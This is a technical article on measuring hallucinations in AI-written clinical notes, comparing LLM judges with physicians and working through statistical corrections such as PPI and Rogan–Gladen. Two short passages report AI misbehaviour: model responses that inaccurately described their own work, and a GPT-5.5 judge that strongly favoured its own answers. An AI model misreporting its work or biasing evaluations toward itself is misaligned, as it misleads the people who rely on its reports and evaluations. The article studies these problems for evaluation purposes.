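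Seven physicians answered the same questions, and their majority vote served as the reference. On summaries from a system based on GPT-4o, the jury's kappa with that reference was 0.81, while a single physician's kappa with the other six averaged 0.67. On a second system, the jury's kappa was 0.75, about the same as a single physician's. Unlike Kohli's panel, the jury also did better than any of its members.

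This is good evidence that a jury can replace a physician in checking for omissions, but not in checking for hallucinations. The jury would pass a summary that contained all three facts and an invented allergy line. A second check looks for statements that contradict the chosen facts, but the published agreement figures don't cover it, and a check against three facts can't find most unsupported statements anyway.

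Tamber and colleagues addressed unsupported statements directly with FaithJudge. It uses FaithBench, a set of 75 articles, each with ten human-labelled summaries by different models. To judge one summary, the model also receives the other nine and their labels, which show which details of the article other models got wrong, and where.

On FaithBench, OpenAI's o3-mini reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0% with these examples, while the best judge without them scored 68.8%. Even with the examples, o3-mini missed 74 of 396 hallucinated summaries (19%). FaithBench is unusually hard because it uses articles on which detectors had disagreed. On RAGTruth the gain was smaller, from 81.6% to 85.4% for question answering and from 80.3% to 84.9% for summaries.

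FaithJudge needs human labels on other outputs from the same source, so it can't help with a new patient's consultation. It suits a fixed test set that a team reruns after every update. A hospital with 25 test consultations could have clinicians label several notes for each one, and the judge could use those labels to assess new notes on the same consultations. The hospital could reuse the labels for years, as long as the new system makes similar mistakes.

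*LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared models with crowdworkers at marking the exact words that were wrong in weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports that models had written from data. The crowdworkers had passed a qualifying test, which 50 of 230 applicants passed. The researchers then inspected a sample of 108 spans marked by the models and 108 marked by the crowdworkers. They judged 52 of the models' spans and 49 of the crowdworkers' spans fully correct.

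The models and crowdworkers were therefore about equally unreliable, and they often marked different spans. Even the models' correct spans overlapped with human ones by only 24% when the error type had to match, and by 51% when it did not. A team that treated the crowdworkers' labels as the truth would have counted many of the models' correct flags as mistakes, as happened to GPT-5 in Cecil and Freedman's study. The models were far cheaper, at $3.60 per 1,000 texts for o3-mini compared with $500 for crowdworkers.

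The models depended on written guidelines that the researchers had refined over several rounds. Without the detailed guidelines, Llama 3.3's F1 against expert labels fell from 0.20 to 0.11, and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.25 to 0.20. Adding five examples helped Llama but hurt DeepSeek. Those examples came from other texts. FaithJudge's examples may help more because they come from the same source as the text being judged.

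### Agreement when there is little to find

Recent studies with newer models often report nearly perfect agreement, but some of them contain almost no errors for the judge to catch. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) reports a check on 105 responses from five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The judge agreed with the researchers on whether the response described its own work faithfully in 102 cases (97%), but it had labelled every response faithful and so missed all three inaccuracies.

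In *MedCaseAgent* (2026), the judge and clinicians agreed in all 30 hallucination assessments of medical case reports, and every verdict was a pass. The paper treats this as support for using the judge at scale. The judge raised no false alarms on those reports, but the sample contained no hallucinations, so the result doesn't measure how often the judge would catch one.

Judges have also done well on samples with plenty of errors:

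| Study | What the judge labelled | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) | Whether a model kept to a particular claim in a document | Matched the majority of five people on 100 of 100 outputs |
| *ClinHallu* (2026) | Hallucinations at three stages of medical reasoning | 90 to 92% agreement with people, who agreed with each other 91 to 93% of the time |
| *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) | Hallucinations in computer code | 93% recall and 89% precision on 138 responses |

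These tasks are easier, or at least better defined, than reading a whole clinical note. In the study with the perfect result, the researchers knew in advance which claim mattered, and a detailed rubric described eight ways a model could respond to it. In the study of code, the researchers re-examined their own labels only where the judge disagreed with them. That probably corrected some human mistakes, but it would also have missed any mistakes the judge shared and made the judge look more accurate.

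Judges may also be more lenient than a careful clinician. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) had four judges and two independent clinicians assess 50 responses to medical questions that lacked important details. The stricter clinician accepted 52% of the responses, and the judges' acceptance rates were 14 to 32 percentage points higher. The evidence of leniency was weaker when the judges were compared with the other clinician. A hospital would have to choose which clinician's standard to use before calling the judges too lenient.

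### Uses for unchecked labels

A team can use a judge's labels without checking them first if a person will review whatever the judge flags. For example, a hospital might have a judge screen every note and send the most suspicious ones to a clinician. The clinician spends a few minutes on each false alarm, but may also find real errors that everyone would otherwise have missed. The hospital should not treat the remaining notes as error-free.

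Judge labels can also reveal large changes in the hallucination rate. Suppose a judge has 70% sensitivity and 97% specificity, and a prompt change raises the share of hallucinated sentences from 2% to 8%. In 2,000 sentences from each version, the judge will flag about 87 before the change and 167 after it, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the true rate rises only to 2.5%, the judge will flag about 94, and chance alone could easily produce that increase.

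This works only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on both versions. The team should keep the judge's model and prompt fixed. If the vendor retires the model, the team should run the replacement on both the old and new outputs. The judge could also wrongly flag more outputs from a new system that paraphrases more, even if that system is no less faithful.

Comparing models from different companies is riskier. Tamber and colleagues had three judges assess 511 responses from each of three models. The judges counted 52, 31 and 71 hallucinated responses from Gemini 2.0 Flash. All three ranked Llama 4 Maverick last but disagreed about whether Gemini or o3-mini was best. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), which concerns overall quality rather than faithfulness, found that GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers so strongly that its rankings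 correlated negatively with those of medical specialists. A team choosing between two vendors should use a judge from neither and have people check the result if it is close.

People also need to check the judge's labels before a team uses them to choose a detector, report a hallucination rate or approve a system whose errors could hurt someone. The check should include real errors that clinicians found without seeing the judge's output, and the team should report how many the judge missed. The team should also take a separate sample of supported sentences and count how many the judge wrongly flagged.

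## Estimating the hallucination rate from few human labels

A team can estimate the hallucination rate from a few hundred random sentences labelled by a clinician. But hallucinations are rare, so one or two more in the sample can change the estimate a lot. Adding an automated judge's labels on thousands of other outputs can make the estimate more stable, but only if the team corrects for the judge's mistakes, and some corrections produce a worse estimate than the human labels alone.

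### Human labels alone

Suppose the clinician finds 7 hallucinations in 500 randomly chosen sentences, a rate of 1.4%. Another random 500 would probably give a slightly different rate. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For a share *p* found in *n* independent items, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*), which is 0.53 percentage points here.

The textbook 95% confidence interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which gives 0.4% to 2.4%. This works badly for rare events, because the true range is lopsided: the rate can't fall below zero but could be well above the estimate. The Wilson interval handles this better. With *z* = 1.96, it is

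(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*),

or 0.7% to 2.9% for the clinician's sample. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran simulations of samples with fewer than 100 items and recommends the Wilson interval for yes-or-no labels. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, were too narrow in nearly every test. If the sample contains no hallucinations, every resample contains none either, and an ordinary bootstrap gives an interval from 0% to 0%.

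A system that sometimes hallucinates can still produce a sample with no hallucinations. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* sentences is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would produce such a sample at least 5% of the time is about 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If reviewers find no hallucinations in 300 sentences, the rate could still be about 1%, or nearly 10% if they checked only 30.

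The table shows how many sentences a team needs if the true rate is about 1.5%. The hours are based on the optimistic reading speed used earlier, 4.5 minutes per 29-sentence note.

| Goal | Sentences | Hours for one reader |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of ±1 point | 570 | 1.5 |
| Margin of ±0.5 points | 2,270 | 6 |
| Margin of ±0.25 points | 9,080 | 23 |
| 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1.5% to 1.0% | 7,700 from each version | 40 |

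Halving the margin of error requires a reviewer to check four times as many outputs. A hospital can therefore learn in an afternoon that its hallucination rate is closer to 1% than 5%, but it would need a week of a clinician's time to confirm that a new prompt removed a third of the hallucinations.

### Sentences from the same note

Those figures assume that sentences are independent, but sentences from the same note aren't. If a draft attributes a spouse's transplant to the patient, the mistake may appear in the history, the assessment and the plan. Once a reader has found one of these errors, the others add little information about the system's overall hallucination rate.

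Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of sentences read per note and *r* is the correlation between sentences in the same note. With 29 sentences per note, a correlation of just 0.05 gives a design effect of 2.4. If the clinician's 500 sentences came from 17 complete notes, they would be as informative as about 208 independent ones, and the interval around 1.4% would widen to roughly 0.5% to 4.1%.

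Taking one sentence from each of 500 notes would avoid the problem, but the clinician would have to read 500 transcripts. Taking a few sentences from each of about 100 notes is a reasonable compromise. Whatever the team chooses, it should calculate the interval from differences between notes, not between sentences.

GLIDE, a free software library for such estimates, does this by averaging within each group first. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) describes GLIDE and suggests having at least about 50 labelled groups before relying on the usual formulas, so seventeen notes would be too few. Averaging by group also gives a short note as much weight as a long one, so if error rates vary with length, the result will differ from the share of all sentences that are hallucinated.

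### Unequal chances of selection

A team may want to label a larger share of the outputs it considers risky, such as notes from telephone appointments. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 telephone notes and 9,000 notes from in-person visits, and labels 250 of each. It finds hallucinations in 20 of the telephone notes (8%) and 5 of the in-person notes (2%). Pooling them gives 25 in 500, or 5%, nearly double the correct estimate, because telephone notes make up half the sample but only a tenth of all notes. Weighting each group by its share of all notes gives 0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.6%.

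The general rule is to weight each labelled item by one divided by its chance of selection. Each telephone note had a one in four chance, so it counts as 4 notes, and each of the others counts as 36. The 20 hallucinated telephone notes and 5 hallucinated others therefore give 20 × 4 + 5 × 36 = 260 hallucinated notes in 10,000, the same 2.6%.

This works only if every output had some chance of being selected and the team knows what that chance was. A folder of notes that doctors complained about meets neither condition, and weighting can't correct for that afterwards.

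### An advertised rate of one in 100,000

Some companies advertise hallucination rates so low that very few organisations could check them. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts clinical summaries for hospitals. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company had advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which equals 0.001%.

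Paxton called Pieces' figures "likely inaccurate", Healthcare Dive reported. Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its rate. The settlement involved no payment. Its terms run for five years, though Pieces told HIPAA Journal that the state can rescind them after one. Pieces must also disclose how it defines and calculates the measures it advertises, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper (2024).

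By the rule of three, showing that a rate is below 1 in 100,000 requires checking about 300,000 randomly chosen outputs and finding no severe hallucinations. If reviewers found one, they would need to check about 470,000. At 4.5 minutes per summary, 300,000 summaries would take 22,500 hours, or about 11 years for one full-time reader. If the rate is per sentence, about 10,300 summaries of 29 sentences each would be enough, or more if errors cluster.

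Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, so it had plenty of text to sample. At the advertised limit, those summaries would contain 54 severe hallucinations. The company could have had a judge screen the summaries and people read only the flagged ones, but the claim would then depend on the judge's sensitivity to severe hallucinations, which takes many real examples to measure.

The words "critical" and "severe" matter too. A system could meet this standard and still make frequent errors that its owner classifies as minor.

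### Correcting the judge's count

A team can estimate the hallucination rate from the share of outputs that a judge flags, but it has to correct that share for the judge's false alarms and missed errors.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Let θ be the true hallucination rate. The judge correctly flags a share of the hallucinated outputs equal to its sensitivity, and wrongly flags a share of the supported ones equal to 1 − specificity. The total share it flags is therefore

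flagged share = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

θ = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In an invented example, a judge flags 500 of 10,000 outputs, or 5%. The team also draws a separate random sample of 500 outputs, called the calibration sample, which both the judge and human reviewers label.

| | Humans flag | Humans do not flag | Total |
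|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Judge does not flag | 3 | 472 | 475 |
| Total | 13 | 487 | 500 |

The judge's sensitivity is 10 ÷ 13, or 76.9%, and its specificity is 472 ÷ 487, or 96.9%. The corrected rate is (0.050 + 0.969 − 1) ÷ (0.769 + 0.969 − 1), or 2.6%, about half the 5.0% that the judge flagged.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), introduced in 2023, gives the same estimate without calculating sensitivity or specificity. It subtracts the judge's average error on the calibration sample from the share flagged in the large set. The judge flagged 5.0% of the calibration sample and the humans flagged 2.6%, so the judge's rate was 2.4 points too high. Subtracting 2.4 points from the 5.0% flagged in the large set leaves 2.6%.

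The two methods give the same estimate only because the judge flagged 5% of each set. If it had flagged 6% of the large set, Rogan–Gladen would have given 4.0% and PPI 3.6%.

*ARES* (2023), by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, was an early application of PPI to retrieval-augmented systems. It trained small judges on synthetic questions and answers, then used a small human-labelled set to correct their scores, including those for faithfulness.

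### When the correction costs more than it gains

The 13 errors in 500 human labels already gave 2.6%, so the judge is useful only if it makes that figure more precise. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance, which is the square of the standard error, for each method. Applied to the example, their formulas give these results:

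| Method | Standard error, in points | Random human labels that would be equally precise |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.15 | 191 |
| Plain PPI | 0.87 | 335 |
| 500 human labels alone | 0.71 | 500 |
| PPI++ | 0.61 | 691 |

If the team had used Rogan–Gladen or plain PPI, running a judge on 10,000 outputs would have made its estimate less precise.

The variance of plain PPI has one part from the large set and one from the calibration sample. The first is tiny, at 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 10,000. The second depends on how often the judge and the humans disagree. They disagreed 18 times, and there were only 13 hallucinations, so the correction for the judge's mistakes is noisier than a simple count of the hallucinations. As a rule of thumb, plain PPI beats human labels alone only when the judge's mistakes are rarer than the hallucinations. At a prevalence of 1.5%, the judge would have to be right more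 than 98.5% of the time.

PPI++, a tuned version, gives the judge less influence. Its estimate is

human share + λ × (judge's share in the large set − judge's share in the calibration sample).

Setting the weight λ to 1 gives plain PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best weight depends on how much more often flagged outputs contain hallucinations than unflagged ones. In the calibration sample, humans found hallucinations in 40% of the flagged outputs and 0.6% of the others, a difference of about 39 percentage points. An extra flag in the large set should therefore count as about 0.39 of an error, rather than the whole error that plain PPI counts. A small adjustment for the sizes of the two sets lowers λ to 0.37. If the judge had flagged 6% of the large set, PPI++ would have moved the estimate only from 2.6% to 3.0%.

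Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that, in large samples, plain PPI is always at least as precise as Rogan–Gladen, and that no standard method is more precise than PPI++ for yes-or-no labels when both sets come from the same population. Their simulations start at a prevalence of 10%, so they don't cover the lower rates typical of sentences in clinical notes. The formulas still apply at those rates, but the approximations behind them become unreliable when the calibration sample has only a few errors.

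If the team ran the judge on a million outputs instead of 10,000, the standard error of PPI++ would fall only from 0.61 to 0.60 points, because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 500 human labels.

### Using the judge to choose what people read

The team can get more from those 500 labels by using the judge's flags to help choose which outputs people label. Suppose people label 250 of the 500 flagged outputs and 250 of the 9,500 unflagged ones. Each labeled output then counts as 2 if it was flagged and as 38 if it wasn't. If people find 100 hallucinations among the flagged outputs they label and 2 among the unflagged ones, the estimated rate is (100 × 2 + 2 × 38) ÷ 10,000, or 2.8%.

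With a judge as accurate as the one in the example, this design has a standard error of about 0.5 points, lower than PPI++ achieves with a random sample. Labelling about 120 flagged and 380 unflagged outputs would reduce it to about 0.45. Most of the uncertainty comes from errors the judge missed, so most of the labelling should go to unflagged outputs, whereas a team looking for examples of hallucinations would mostly read flagged ones. A single error can still change the estimate noticeably, since finding a third among the 250 unflagged outputs would raise it from 2.8% to 3.1%.

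GLIDE offers a finer version, in which each output's chance of selection is proportional to a score for the judge's uncertainty. Merad and colleagues point out that poor scores don't bias the estimate, because the weights correct for them, but that every score must be above zero. An output with no chance of selection can't contribute to the estimate, however wrong the judge was about it.

The researchers tested the library on 568 conversations between users and AI assistants, in which experts had already marked unsafe behaviour. A judge rated 65.5% of the conversations as risky, compared with 52.5% for the experts. The researchers then hid all but 100 expert labels and repeated the exercise 1,000 times. Three methods made 100 labels as useful as 143 to 157: PPI++, a version of it that sampled by subject area, and one that sampled by the judge's uncertainty. Sampling by subject area did slightly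 better than the more elaborate sampling by uncertainty. About half the conversations were risky, so the gains may not carry over to a hospital whose notes rarely contain errors.

### Low rates and small mistakes about specificity

Rogan–Gladen did worst in the example mainly because the judge's specificity is uncertain. The estimate of 96.9% came from 487 supported outputs and has a standard error of 0.8 points. If the true specificity were one point lower, the corrected rate would be 1.3% instead of 2.6%, and if it were one point higher, 3.9%. If the specificity were below 95%, the formula would give a negative rate, because false alarms alone would account for more than the 5% of outputs the judge flagged.

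About four-fifths of the Rogan–Gladen variance in the example comes from uncertainty in the specificity estimate. Sensitivity contributes much less, even though its estimate rests on only 13 hallucinations. Because nearly all the outputs are free of hallucinations, a one-point error in specificity changes the estimated hallucination rate much more than a one-point error in sensitivity.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out when the Rogan–Gladen estimate is more precise than an estimate from the same number of human labels alone, assuming unlimited judge labels. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85% even in the best case, when half the outputs are wrong. By their formula, both would have to be at least about 98.6% if only 1.5% of outputs were wrong.

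On Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers, none of the seven judges tested met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller and older model, met it on an easier benchmark. Newer judges may meet it more often, but a prevalence of 1.5% is a much harder test than either benchmark.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues also suggest choosing the mix of hallucinated and supported outputs in the calibration sample to narrow the interval. For the worked example, their rule gives about seven supported outputs per hallucinated one, compared with 37 in the random sample. That would reduce the standard error only from 1.15 to 1.14 points, too little to justify finding 50 more hallucinations.

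### Reusing an old calibration sample

Rogan–Gladen has one real advantage. Suppose the team labelled its calibration sample in March, when the true rate was 2.6%, and by June the rate has risen to 8%. The judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, so it now flags about 9% of outputs. With the March calibration, the methods give these estimates for June:

| Method | Estimate for June (true rate 8%) |
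|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 8.0% |
| Plain PPI | 6.6% |
| PPI++ | 4.1% |
| March human labels alone | 2.6% |

PPI++ is the most precise method when the calibration sample is current, but it is the worst of the three corrections here, where the sample is out of date, because it relies most on the old human labels. Lee and colleagues found the same weakness in plain PPI in simulations where the calibration sample and the test data had different rates, so they recommend Rogan–Gladen.

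Using a few human labels to correct a judge's estimate of the hallucination rate assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the human-labeled examples as on the rest. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that this assumption often fails when a team applies one correction to two models. The correction can then reverse which model appears to hallucinate less.

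For example, suppose system A hallucinates in 3% of outputs and system B in 2%. The judge's sensitivity is 80% for both, but its specificity is 97% on A and 95% on B, perhaps because B paraphrases more and the judge wrongly flags some paraphrases. It flags 5.3% of A's outputs and 6.5% of B's. If the team corrects both rates using the judge's sensitivity and specificity on A, it gets 3.0% for A and 4.5% for B. The correction widens the apparent gap from 1.2 to 1.5 percentage points, and the team rejects B, the better system.

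Fiedler had two judges mark the answers that two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave to biology questions. The judges marked factual correctness, not faithfulness. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, judge Mistral Large | Gemma's estimated lead, judge Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −11.5 points |
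| Rogan–Gladen, one correction for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, a separate correction for each | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, a separate correction for each | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The shared correction gave the wrong result for both judges, with 95% intervals entirely below zero. Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections gave intervals about 100 points wide. PPI++ picked the right model but estimated its lead at about three times the true size.

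The judges were very bad at marking Gemma's answers. Fiedler measures this with Youden's *J*, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1, the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula. A perfect judge has a *J* of 1, and a judge that guesses has a *J* of 0. Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Dividing by a number as small as 0.09 magnifies every other error in the estimate. The judge in the worked example has a *J* of 0.74, so it would magnify errors far less.

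Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model, and the difference between them, before using a shared correction, but this check isn't enough. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied and the difference in *J* was small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 with the other.

A hospital that compares two vendors, or an old prompt with a new one, therefore needs human labels on both. Reviewing takes less time if both are tested on the same consultations, because reviewers read each transcript only once.

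### Errors that the human reviewers missed

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. Lee and colleagues state this assumption and leave disagreement between people to future work. If reviewers raise no false alarms but catch only half of the hallucinations, every method in the worked example will estimate 2.6% when the true rate is 5.2%. If they catch one in five, roughly the recall of the first-pass reviewers of medical chatbot answers, the same estimate would mean a true rate of 13%. The confidence interval doesn't include this error because it covers only sampling error.

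The correction can also discard good evidence. In the example, the judge flagged 15 outputs that the reviewers had accepted, and both methods count all 15 as the judge's mistakes, though some may be real hallucinations. Suppose an adjudicator reads the 18 disagreements, upholds 9 of those 15 flags and confirms the 3 errors that only the humans found. The calibration sample then contains 22 hallucinations, and every estimate rises to 4.4%, which changes the answer by more than two standard errors. The judge's specificity rises from 96.9% to 98.7%.

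Nobody flagged the other 472 outputs. If the adjudicator checks 100 of them and finds no hallucinations, then by the rule of three, up to 3% of the 472 could still be hallucinations, or about 14 more. Adding those would bring the overall hallucination rate to 7.2%.

### Very small calibration samples

With fewer than about 100 human labels, the choice of method greatly affects how precise the estimate is. Chen, Lu and colleagues estimated how often people preferred one model's answers to another's, using 41 to 49 human labels per comparison. Their 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with plain PPI, and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen, wide enough to cover most of the range from 0% to 100%.

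*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) reduces this instability by restricting the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate to ranges that are plausible given the calibration sample, then finding the hallucination rate that best fits all the labels. This adds a little bias but reduces random error. The paper reports a mean squared error up to about 9% lower than comparable methods, or 30% lower when outputs were also grouped by the judge's confidence, with the largest gains when labels were fewest.

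Arawjo built a free tool called evalstats that chooses a method automatically. It reports no corrected results with fewer than 15 human labels, and Arawjo advises collecting at least 30 for each system or version. The benefit depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. With *m* human labels out of *N* outputs in all, PPI++ is worth about

*m* ÷ (1 − ρ²(1 − *m*/*N*))

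human labels. Arawjo recommends aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, which makes each human label worth about one and a half, and dropping the judge if ρ² is below 0.2. The judge in the worked example has a ρ² of 0.29, so it is useful but not very.

Thirty labels may be enough when half the outputs are wrong, but they are far too few for rare hallucinations. At a prevalence of 1.5%, a random sample of 30 contains no hallucination 64% of the time. In those cases, the team can't calculate the judge's sensitivity.

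Perfect agreement on a small sample is also misleading. If a judge and a clinician both pass all 30 outputs, PPI treats the judge as flawless. Arawjo suggests adding two made-up items to the labelled set, one false alarm and one missed error, so that the interval allows for mistakes the sample was too small to contain. The team should disclose that it added these items.

High agreement doesn't remove the need for a correction either. Researchers usually describe a kappa of 0.81 as almost perfect. In Arawjo's simulations of yes-or-no labels, a judge with that kappa could still produce a false finding of a difference between two systems about 37% of the time, compared with the usual target of 5%, if it favoured one system for an irrelevant reason.

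One demonstration used synthetic scores for 60 pieces of written feedback in two styles. The judge rewarded length, so its scores showed no difference between the styles, although the plainer style's true score was 1.5 points higher out of 25. With 15 human labels for each style, the corrected estimate was a gain of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. That is a good result from very few labels, but a score on a 25-point scale carries much more information than a yes-or-no label that is nearly always "no".

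Arawjo, like Merad and colleagues, requires that nobody has tuned the judge on the calibration sample, because tuning would make the correction too small. Even rewording a prompt after looking at a few disagreements counts as tuning.

Arawjo warns against bootstrap intervals below 100 items, but GLIDE offers them as the fallback when there are fewer than about 50 labels. The detailed bootstrap results from Merad and colleagues used 500 labels and a true rate of 55%, so they don't show how well the fallback works with a few dozen labels and a rare error. A hospital in that position should probably report the Wilson interval from its human labels and collect more labels.

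Repeated checks also make false alarms more likely. If each weekly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the checks are independent, a hospital whose hallucination rate never changes has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. GLIDE includes a monitor that keeps the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit however often the team checks. The monitor compares the average over all weeks so far with a fixed threshold, so it reacts slowly to a new problem after a long good period. It also needs at least 50 human labels in each batch, and at a prevalence of 1.5%, nearly half of 50-label batches would contain no hallucinations.
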